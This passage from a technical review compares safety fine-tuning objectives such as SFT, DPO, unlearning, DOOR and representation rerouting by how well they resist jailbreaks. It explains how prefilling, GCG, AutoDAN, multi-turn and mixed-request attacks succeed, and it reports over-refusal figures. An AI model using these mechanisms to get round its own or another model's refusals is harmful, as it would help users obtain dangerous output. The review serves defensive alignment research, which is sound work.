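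How well a reward model ranks responses to jailbreaks may not predict how well the resulting chat model resists them. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train a language model and the other to check it. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the first giving higher scores. This suggests that the language model had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model training it. A reward model that ranks 187 fixed pairs well could have similar flaws that reinforcement learning would exploit. But a poor ranking of jailbroken responses does direct damage only if such responses come up during training. If the reinforcement learning prompts include no jailbreaks, the reward model may never score a response to one, and the chat model's robustness will depend on how well its refusals generalise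 from other prompts.

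## Three objectives compared on an artificial language

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained an SFT model and a preference-optimised model on the same safety prompts and then attacked both, which none of the early RLHF projects had done. They used an artificial language so that they could decide exactly which inputs were unsafe and which jailbreaks the training data left out. The experiment was less realistic as a result, with models that had about three million parameters and had never been trained on English.

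### A language with unsafe requests

Every input in the language consists of two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens. Each task token stands for a substitution rule, which swaps each token in the vocabulary for another, one for one. To answer correctly, the model applies one rule to the text and the other to the result. The text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a sequence by expanding symbols into further symbols until only tokens remain. In the request "design a bicycle", "design" would be the task and "bicycle" the text.

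Whether a request is unsafe usually depends on the combination of task and subject. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. To imitate this, Jain and colleagues divided the branches at the third level of the grammar's tree into two groups. Eight of the ten tasks used in safety training are safe with text from the first group. With text from the second group, six of those eight become unsafe and the other two stay safe. The remaining two tasks are unsafe with text from either group.

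Pretraining and instruction tuning used four grammars, in which the same task token could stand for different substitutions, so the model had to take the context into account. The resulting model followed every instruction, safe or not. Safety training then taught it to keep following safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a repeated "null" token, the language's version of a refusal.

Jain and colleagues built three jailbreaks, none of which appeared in the safety training data. The names in the table are descriptive labels.

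| Jailbreak | Construction | English counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | One task is safe with the text and the other is unsafe | Asking for both the history and the design of a bomb |
| Mixed text | The text combines material from safe and unsafe branches | Asking for the design of a bicycle and a bomb |
| Unfamiliar task | Safety training never included one of the task tokens | Asking in a language that safety training did not cover |

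Mixed tasks and mixed text simulate competing objectives, since each input contains something to follow and something to refuse. The unfamiliar task simulates mismatched generalisation. Jain and colleagues withheld two task tokens from safety training, each of which calls for the same substitution as a token they kept, so the model had learned to refuse the same operation when it was requested with a different token.

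### The three objectives

Jain and colleagues compared SFT with DPO and with unlearning, a method that developers more often use to make a model forget particular data. SFT uses its usual loss on the chosen response. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the other two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearning}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

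$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \gamma\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For an unsafe input, the chosen response $y_w$ is the null token and the rejected response $y_l$ is the instructed answer. For a safe input the two are swapped, so the pairs also discourage over-refusal. Unlearning, like unlikelihood training, counts here as preference optimisation.

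Jain and colleagues used a variant of DPO. Standard DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses the same weight, but they set $\beta$, the weight on the chosen response, to 0.1 and $\gamma$, the weight on the rejected one, to 0.01 or 0.002, which is a tenth or a fiftieth as much. They picked values that gave close to 100% accuracy on both safe and unsafe inputs. They ran each method for 10,000 steps at two learning rates, a medium one of $10^{-4}$ and a small one of $10^{-5}$. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters.

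### How well the attacks worked

The scores below are percentages of output tokens, from test sets of 1,000 inputs each. "Followed" means the tokens match the instructed answer, so a lower score is safer in the last three columns.

| Objective | Learning rate | Safe, followed | Unsafe, refused | Unsafe, followed | Mixed tasks | Mixed text | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Medium | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
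| SFT | Small | 99.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | Medium | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO | Small | 98.7 | 100.0 | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Unlearning | Medium | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Unlearning | Small | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |

DPO and unlearning were harder to attack than SFT in every comparison at the same learning rate, but the size of the advantage varied widely. At the medium rate, mixed-task attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against DPO and 88.1% against SFT, a difference of 57 points. For mixed text and the unfamiliar task, the difference was only 3 or 4 points, and both attacks still succeeded against DPO more than 96% of the time. All six models look equally safe when judged by their refusals of ordinary unsafe inputs.

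Two of the columns are hard to reconcile. The SFT model at the medium rate refused 99.8% of unsafe inputs yet followed the instruction 51.6% of the time, and Jain and colleagues do not explain how both can be true. They may have scored each token of the instructed answer with the correct earlier tokens already in place. In that case "followed" would measure how readily a model continues a harmful answer that has already begun, and the jailbreak columns might overstate how often the model would start one. The ranking of the objectives could still hold, but the percentages are not directly comparable with attack success rates on real models.

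### A small change to the weights

The explanation that Jain and colleagues give for these results begins with the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each block that multiply the incoming activations by matrices of weights. Activations are the numbers that represent the input at a given point in the model. Let $W$ be one such matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change that training makes to it. For incoming activations $a$, the layer then computes

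$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top} a)\,u_i$$

The sum is the singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$ applied to $a$. Each $v_i$ is a pattern the change responds to, $\sigma_i$ is how strongly it responds, and $u_i$ is the direction it adds to the layer's output.

Jain and colleagues found that the patterns $v_i$ matched unsafe inputs much better than safe ones, for which the added term was close to zero. The directions $u_i$ lay mostly outside those that $W$ itself could produce. Safety training therefore barely changed how the model processed safe inputs, but gave unsafe ones a component that the earlier model could not have computed. The second finding is partly due to the shape of $W$, which turns 192 numbers into 768. Its outputs span at most a quarter of the available dimensions, so even a random change would fall mostly outside them. But the effect was weaker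 in a control model that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned only to follow instructions.

The added component separates the activations into two clusters, one for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs. To measure the separation, Jain and colleagues took each input's distance from the average unsafe activation and subtracted its distance from the average safe one. The result was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, especially in the deeper layers. The gap was wider after DPO or unlearning than after SFT. The unsafe cluster also stretched along a single direction. After DPO at the medium rate, that direction accounted for about 62% of the cluster's spread, compared with 12% for the main direction of the safe cluster.

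Safety training also made the model less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. The measure here is the local Lipschitz constant, the size of the gradient of the model's top output score with respect to the input:

$$\text{Lip}(x) = \lVert \nabla_x f_\theta(x) \rVert_2$$

The output's sensitivity to changes in the input fell for unsafe inputs, most of all under DPO and unlearning, and rose for safe ones. Lower sensitivity means that an attacker has to change the input more to get a different output. Jain and colleagues attribute the fall to the uniformity of refusals, since the target for every unsafe input is the same repeated token. Real refusals vary more, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

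Successful jailbreaks escape the mechanism because $\Delta W$ barely responds to them. Their activations lie close to those of safe inputs, so the model processes them as it would safe inputs. This evidence is partly circular, because Jain and colleagues analysed only attacks that had worked, and an input that the model treats as safe is likely to have activations somewhere in the model that resemble those of safe inputs. They also ran a more convincing test, using an attack whose strength they could adjust. They added between one and ten artificial input vectors, which they optimised to make the model comply. The more vectors they added, the closer the activations moved to the safe cluster.

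### Objective, rejected responses or amount of training

All the models started from the same parameters and trained on the same prompts with the same chosen responses, so differences in prompts cannot explain the 57-point gap between SFT and DPO. None of the models trained on jailbreaks, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would remain if the training data included them.

DPO and unlearning used rejected responses, which SFT lacked, but these responses added unusually little information here. The rejected response to an unsafe input is the correct result of two substitutions that the starting model could already perform, and the rejected response to a safe input is the null token. Beyond learning to avoid these responses, the model could gain little from them. This makes the contrast in the loss a likelier cause than it would be in natural language, where rejected responses can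 contain a lot of new material. A run with uninformative rejected responses, such as random tokens, would have been a useful check.

The effect of the learning rate is harder to isolate. Under SFT, raising it tenfold reduced the success rate of mixed tasks only from 92.5% to 88.1%. Under DPO, the rate fell from 56.1% to 31.5%, but Jain and colleagues had also increased $\gamma$ fivefold, giving the rejected responses more weight. For unlearning they increased $\gamma$ tenfold, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated for either method. However, the higher setting made both methods slightly easier to attack with mixed text and the unfamiliar task.

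An experiment on model weights complicates the case for preference optimisation. Jain and colleagues scaled the weight change from safety training, $\Delta W$, by setting the weights to $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the model before safety training, $\alpha = 1$ gives the trained model and larger values extend the change further. For SFT, values above 1 made jailbreaks less successful with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs. DPO and unlearning showed no such trend. Adding the weight change from unlearning to the SFT model also made it more resistant to jailbreaks.

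SFT seems to have moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. A plausible reason is that its loss can barely fall further once the model gives the refusal a probability near 1, while the other two losses can keep falling as the log-probability of the rejected response drops. This would still be an effect of the objective, but if a developer can recover part of it by extending the SFT weight change, that part does not require preference pairs.

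### Checks on real language models

Jain and colleagues tested parts of their account on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using short prompts that combined a task with an object. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in Meta's chat versions but not in the pretrained versions. In Llama-2, the weight change from the pretrained to the chat version lay mostly outside the directions of the original weights, and moving further along it increased the separation between the clusters. Meta had not released a model with instruction tuning alone, so these comparisons combine the effects of instruction tuning and safety training. The effects of SFT and preference optimisation cannot be separated either, because the chat models had gone through both. In their conference slides, Jain and colleagues describe the controlled setting as a source of "plausible hypotheses", which seems a fair assessment.

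Later work on larger models supports the account only in part. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, one with SFT and the other with DPO. Both methods shifted the activations along a few directions. One dominant direction predicted refusal, and smaller ones corresponded to features such as role play and hypothetical stories. Here the training prompts included jailbreaks, which may be why the model acquired features for recognising them. In the final layer, the SFT shift narrowed to one direction while the DPO shift became more varied. Pan, Liu and colleagues suspect that the paired data caused this difference but did not test it.

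Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, challenge the idea that the weight change is specific to safety. They fine-tuned five safety-trained Llama and Qwen models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update along the main directions of the safety change. Those directions strengthened both mathematical ability and harmfulness. The same pattern appeared in a model whose safety training consisted of DPO alone. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts also occupied overlapping regions. This counts against a separate safety mechanism that a developer could isolate and protect, but it does not rule out clusters, since two groups can have different averages and still vary along the same directions.

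The claim that jailbreaks look like safe inputs has less support. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that successful attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat lay between the harmful and harmless groups at layer 5 but among the harmful requests by layer 15. *HARC* (2026) found that the result varies by attack. A persona prompt suppressed the model's refusal signal but left its harmfulness signal intact, and an attack that rewrites requests automatically did roughly the opposite. Only an attack that disguises requests as code suppressed both signals and ended up close to harmless prompts. A model can evidently register that a request is harmful and still comply, which the artificial language can't easily represent because it has only a single split between safe and unsafe.

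Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) later made a closely similar comparison of objectives in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, training three pretrained models with SFT and with ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. They measured attack success on two sets of jailbreaks, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT (which also includes some plain requests), and over-refusal on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Each cell gives the SFT figure and then the ORPO figure.

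| Model | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% → 21.8% | 34.3% → 1.2% | 59.6% → 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% → 3.4% | 31.0% → 0.0% | 36.0% → 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 3.8% | 62.4% → 32.0% |

ORPO did better on every measure, so its resistance to jailbreaks did not come from refusing harmless requests more often. The models' internal directions associated with refusal after SFT and after ORPO were more like each other than like the direction after SFT on written-out safety reasoning. This fits the earlier sign that SFT and preference methods change the weights in related directions.

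But the training data differed, although Nguyen, Dras and Naseem describe it as matched. SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO used 11,179 BeaverTails prompts, because it needed a rejected response for each one. The ORPO models may have resisted jailbreaks better simply because they saw nearly three times as many safety prompts.

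## Training models to refuse after a harmful opening

Safety data can have gaps in its responses as well as its prompts. In a typical training example the refusal starts at the first word, so the model gets no training in stopping after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that this omission explains several kinds of jailbreak, and that adding a few hundred examples of refusals after a harmful opening can fix much of the problem. Other researchers have since trained models on such examples with both SFT and DPO, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two objectives.

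### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if training has changed a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its responses. The probability of a harmful response $h$ with $n$ tokens is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\prod_{t=2}^{n}\pi_\theta(h_t\mid x, h_{<t})$$

Safety training can make a harmful response very unlikely just by making its opening very unlikely. The probabilities of the later tokens, given a compliant opening, can stay as they were before training. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first tokens of the response, so their low probability no longer matters. GCG, the automated suffix attack, usually searches for text that makes an agreeable opening likely, so it exploits the same weakness less directly.

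Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. That fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", so a few opening words can make an unsafe model look safe. The probabilities that the two versions gave to the tokens of harmful answers differed most for the first few tokens. The chat model gave harmful help 42.1% of the time when its response was prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it was prefilled with 40.

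Meta had trained this model with both SFT and RLHF, so preference optimisation had not prevented the problem. Qi and colleagues trace it to what each stage trains on. People who write SFT examples do not naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse. RLHF scores the model's own responses, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise. DPO's rejected responses are often complete harmful answers, but its loss depends on the log-probability of the whole response. This is the sum of the logarithms of the factors above, so lowering the first few can be enough to make the loss small.

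A model with shallow alignment may still detect harm later in a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful response. The model's activations at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew clearer as the response got longer. If the model already has this signal, training may only need to connect it to refusal, which could explain why a small dataset has a large effect.

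### Examples that return to a refusal

To deepen the alignment of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples". Each combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to produce the refusal from there. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The objective is plain SFT:

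$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The second term trains the model on harmless requests $x'$ paired with its own earlier answers $y'$, to preserve the model's usefulness. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.2. The resulting text is abrupt because the refusal can begin mid-sentence.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
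|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefilling results are the least surprising, because the training examples closely resemble the attack. The model also resisted the other two attacks much better than before, even though they did not appear in the training data, but GCG still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. General quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. These before-and-after figures reflect both the harmful openings and some extra refusal training, since half the examples had no opening.

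Qi and colleagues also changed the loss while keeping the data fixed. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, which raised its ASR from 1.5% to 88.9% under standard SFT. When they repeated the run with a loss that strongly discourages changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens, the ASR reached only 4.6%. With a harmless summarisation dataset, the ASR rose to 23.4% under standard SFT and 3.2% under the constrained loss, while the quality of the summaries was almost the same. The objective can therefore strongly affect whether a model keeps its refusals during later training, but these experiments did not test whether it helps a model acquire them.

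### Why DPO can neglect the refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO's loss is poorly suited to teaching refusals, for two reasons that follow from its gradient.

For one preference pair, let $u = \beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)]$, where $h_\theta$ is again the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. This is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, multiplied by $\beta$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, because the slope of $\sigma$ at $u$ is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $h_\theta(x,y)$ is simply that of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The chain rule then gives

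$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, and the factor $\sigma(-u)$ sets the strength of the push on both responses. The factor starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the lead grows, whichever response produced the lead. An invented example with $\beta = 0.5$ illustrates this:

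| Point in training | Change in log-probability of refusal | Change in log-probability of harmful answer | Loss | Push, $\sigma(-u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Early | +1 | −3 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Late | −1 | −11 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

By the last row, the push is about 1% of its original strength and the loss is almost zero, but the refusal is only 37% as likely as at the start ($e^{-1} \approx 0.37$). DPO has made the harmful answer very unlikely and has nearly stopped training the model to refuse. The SFT loss has no comparable factor that shrinks its push on the refusal towards zero.

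The refusal can lose probability even though the formula contains a term that raises it, because the two responses share parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the chosen response's log-probability by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

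which is negative whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Suppose a model had just two parameters, with $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$. The step is then in the direction $g_w - g_l = (-1,-1)$. It lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 1 unit and the rejected one's by 3, so the gap widens and the loss falls while both responses become less likely. Overlap of this kind is plausible in safety data, since a refusal often repeats words from the request that also appear in the harmful answer. The lost probability goes to responses that are in neither half of the pair.

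Zhao and colleagues respond by separating the two pushes. Their loss, called DOOR, adds the SFT loss on refusals after harmful openings to negative preference optimisation (NPO), which acts only on the harmful answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

NPO's push against the harmful answer weakens as that answer becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. Minimising the answer's probability without such a limit reduced one model to gibberish. In DOOR, suppressing the harmful answer no longer weakens the push towards the refusal. A further version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the refusal tokens, such as "cannot", that are most likely under a DPO-trained model relative to the reference model. Both versions count here as preference optimisation.

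### SFT, DPO and DOOR with the same added examples

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model from Google, on harmful requests from two safety benchmarks. Safety-trained models generated the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to comply generated the harmful answers. The researchers tested prefilling with openings of 3 to 25 tokens on held-out requests from one of the benchmarks. They also tested GCG, AutoDAN (an automated attack that produces more natural-sounding prompts) and multi-turn conversations that build up gradually to the harmful request. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B.

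| Training | Prefilling ASR | GCG ASR | AutoDAN ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

All four trained models, including the DPO model, were trained on refusals after harmful openings. Zhao and colleagues label the DPO run without these examples separately in their figures, and their appendix compares SFT, DPO and DOOR with and without them, plotting the runs without them as curves. This is close to the two-by-two design described earlier, with recovery examples in place of adversarial prompts. DPO resisted prefilling significantly better with the examples than without them, and without them it tended to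 become more vulnerable as the opening grew longer. The examples also helped SFT and DOOR, and they helped SFT more than DPO, so the effect of the data depended on the objective.

On prefilling, SFT beat DPO by 14 points, even though DPO also trained on the harmful answers, which SFT never used. The comparison between DPO and DOOR is better controlled because both losses use the refusal and the harmful answer, and DOOR's prefilling ASR was about a quarter of DPO's. These results suggest that the form of the loss matters, but they do not favour preference optimisation in general, since DOOR did slightly better than SFT on this attack and DPO did worse.

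Two measurements support the gradient-based explanation. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the refusal a lower probability than the original model did. DPO and NPO also changed the model's probabilities mostly at the first few tokens, while the changes from SFT with recovery examples extended further into the response. DPO still cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54.7% to 21.0%, presumably because suppressing the harmful continuation made other responses more likely, including ones that the judge did not consider harmful.

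SFT and DPO had almost the same results on GCG, at 14.3% and 13.3%, but this is a weak test of either. Zhao and colleagues optimised the GCG and AutoDAN attacks against the original model and reused them on every trained version. An attack optimised for one set of weights may fail on another just because the weights have changed. Attacks optimised against the finished SFT and DPO models might have shown a larger difference, or none.

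SFT, DPO and DOOR barely changed the success rate of multi-turn attacks, and W-DOOR lowered it by only 7 points. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the training data lacks multi-turn conversations. On Gemma-2-2B, prefilling attacks succeeded less often after SFT than after DPO (1.0% against 6.0%), but multi-turn attacks succeeded less often after DPO (44.6% against 50.5%).

The prefilling result conflicts with that of Jain and colleagues, who found DPO more robust than SFT in their artificial language. This may be partly because their variant of DPO gave the rejected response little weight and their refusals shared nothing with the harmful answers. Both would limit the loss of probability described above.

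DPO's effect can extend well past the start of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 harmful responses. Staged training suppressed them about three times as much in total. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, up from 3.3 with standard DPO. Staged training also improved resistance to prefilling. The suppression figures cover only the harmful responses, so they don't establish that refusals became more likely.

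### Training on harmful answers without jailbreak prompts

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the model that best resisted GCG and multi-turn attacks was one they had not trained themselves, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with representation rerouting. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed this method, described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, to interrupt harmful answers by acting on a model's internal representations. The model's ASR was 4.5% on GCG, 0.0% on AutoDAN and 21.3% on multi-turn attacks, but 33.8% on prefilling.

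The method does not train on which words to produce. It compares the activations of the model in training with those of a frozen copy, using two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(a_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, a_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\lVert a_{\text{old}}(x_r) - a_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the two models. The first loss applies to harmful text $x_s$ and falls as the angle between the old and new activations grows, reaching zero at a right angle. The second applies to text $x_r$ on which the model should behave as before. After training, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to drift into meaningless text.

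In one sense, the objective produced robustness here without training prompts that matched the attacks. The harmful training text consisted of short requests and harmful answers that an uncensored model had generated, with no jailbreaks around them. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues removed the request from some examples and kept only the answer, because a request on its own would have triggered the model's existing refusals. They also filtered out examples that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing. They covered the range of harmful answers instead of the range of attacks because they reasoned that every successful attack has to end in a harmful answer.

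Zou and colleagues did, however, use attacks from HarmBench's validation set to choose the method's settings. Which harms the answers covered also mattered. When they trained Llama-3 on one category of harm at a time, robustness to another category depended largely on how similar it was to the first, and training on broad categories generalised better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

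Their own prefilling result was far better than the one Zhao and colleagues obtained:

| Prefilling ASR, Llama-3-8B | Original model | With representation rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 54.7% | 33.8% |

Zou and colleagues used a generic opening that agreed to the request, while Zhao and colleagues used the first words of an actual harmful answer. The judges and requests also differed. A harder test cannot fully explain the different results, because the original model did better in the second test. The second set of requests may have included kinds of harm that the rerouting data covered poorly. The other methods in that comparison also had an advantage, because they had trained on requests from the same benchmark and on openings of the same kind. The 33.8% result is therefore weak evidence that rerouting is a worse objective than SFT.

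The over-refusal figures need similar care. On the XSTest test set, Zhao and colleagues measured an over-refusal rate of 40.4% for the rerouted model and 40.9% for the original. But Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in the training text meant to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. They also tested 500 ordinary user requests and found that refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% after rerouting.

Zou and colleagues also varied the loss and the data separately. On Llama-3, replacing the rerouting loss with one that pulled activations towards random directions raised the average ASR over six attacks from 2.5% to 9.7%. Keeping the rerouting loss but removing the harmful answers that appeared without requests from the training data raised it to 5.8%. On Mistral-7B, however, the random-direction loss gave a slightly lower ASR than rerouting (6.1% against 7.0%), so the better loss seems to depend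 on the model.

Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the same harmful and harmless text. It read Llama-3's activations and stopped any response that looked harmful. Averaged over plain requests and four attacks, the ASR fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the classifier and to 3.1% with rerouting, at the same rate of refusals on ordinary requests. Most of the gain therefore did not require changing the model's weights, much as Ganguli and colleagues found when they filtered responses with a reward model. However, the attacks were not designed to fool the classifier, so its 6.8% may be an underestimate.

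### Weighting the reasoning and the answer separately

W-DOOR changes the weight of individual refusal tokens. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, instead work with models that write out their reasoning before answering, and divide each response into the reasoning and the answer. They had found that sound reasoning sometimes led to a harmful answer, and faulty reasoning to a safe one. These cases made up about 15% of the failures.

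For each prompt, the model writes five responses, and GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole. Pairs with sufficiently different overall scores become training data. If $d_r$ and $d_a$ are the differences in harmfulness between the two responses' reasoning and between their answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}$$

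This loss gives the reasoning and the answer separate sigmoids. Standard DPO computes a single lead for the whole response, so a large lead in the reasoning could weaken the gradient on the answer. Here the gradient on the answer fades only when the answer itself gains a lead, which partly avoids the first problem with DPO's gradient. The loss can still lower the probability of the chosen text.

The table gives the average ASR on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that the test rewrote using 20 jailbreak techniques.

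| Model | SFT on refusals | SFT on refusals with reasoning | DPO | Alignment-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

The models in the two SFT columns were trained with the same objective and prompts. When the training responses also explained why the request was harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 4 to 24 points, so the content of the responses clearly had an effect.

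The last two columns are harder to compare because the starting model, prompts and loss all seem to differ. According to the paper's description of its baselines, the DPO model started from SFT without reasoning and trained on pairs from the safety dataset BeaverTails, while alignment-weighted DPO started from SFT with reasoning and trained on jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues trained with both losses on the same dataset, and the weighted loss did better on safety and general knowledge. That is better evidence for the loss, though this model had little room to improve. They measured usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, which would not reveal over-refusal.

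The attack success rate also depended on which model generated the training responses. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs from Llama-2-7B instead of its own, the rate rose from 0.8% to 1.7%. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.9% to 3.1%.

Hu and colleagues' tuning results raise a doubt about the earlier comparison between SFT and DPO. They trained with learning rates of $5\times10^{-7}$ or $10^{-6}$. At $5\times10^{-6}$, Llama-3.2-3B's ASR rose from 0.6% to 6.9% and its MMLU score fell to 26%, about chance level. They describe standard DPO as similarly sensitive to the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for every method, but with much smaller batches, so the rates are not directly comparable. Their DPO version of Llama-3-8B also did not collapse, since it matched SFT on a test of common sense. Still, using a single rate for all methods can favour one of them,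 and this may explain some of SFT's 14-point lead on prefilling.

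## Adding and withholding adversarial prompts

Other experiments have varied which attacks appear among the training prompts while keeping the training objective the same. Training covers an attack if it includes prompts built in the same way, and it generalises if the model also resists attacks built in other ways. A low attack success rate on test prompts produced by the same process as the training prompts is therefore evidence only of coverage.

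### Jailbreaks from real conversations

The attacks in Anthropic's and Meta's early safety data came from people hired to write them. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead studied jailbreaks that users had tried unprompted, drawn from two public logs of ordinary chatbot use. They took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. After reading some 200 of these, they listed 35 jailbreak tactics. They then used GPT-4 to search all the prompts for these tactics and new ones. It found about 105,000 instances of tactics, which fell into 5,688 distinct clusters. The users' prompts combined 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample from Anthropic's published preference data.

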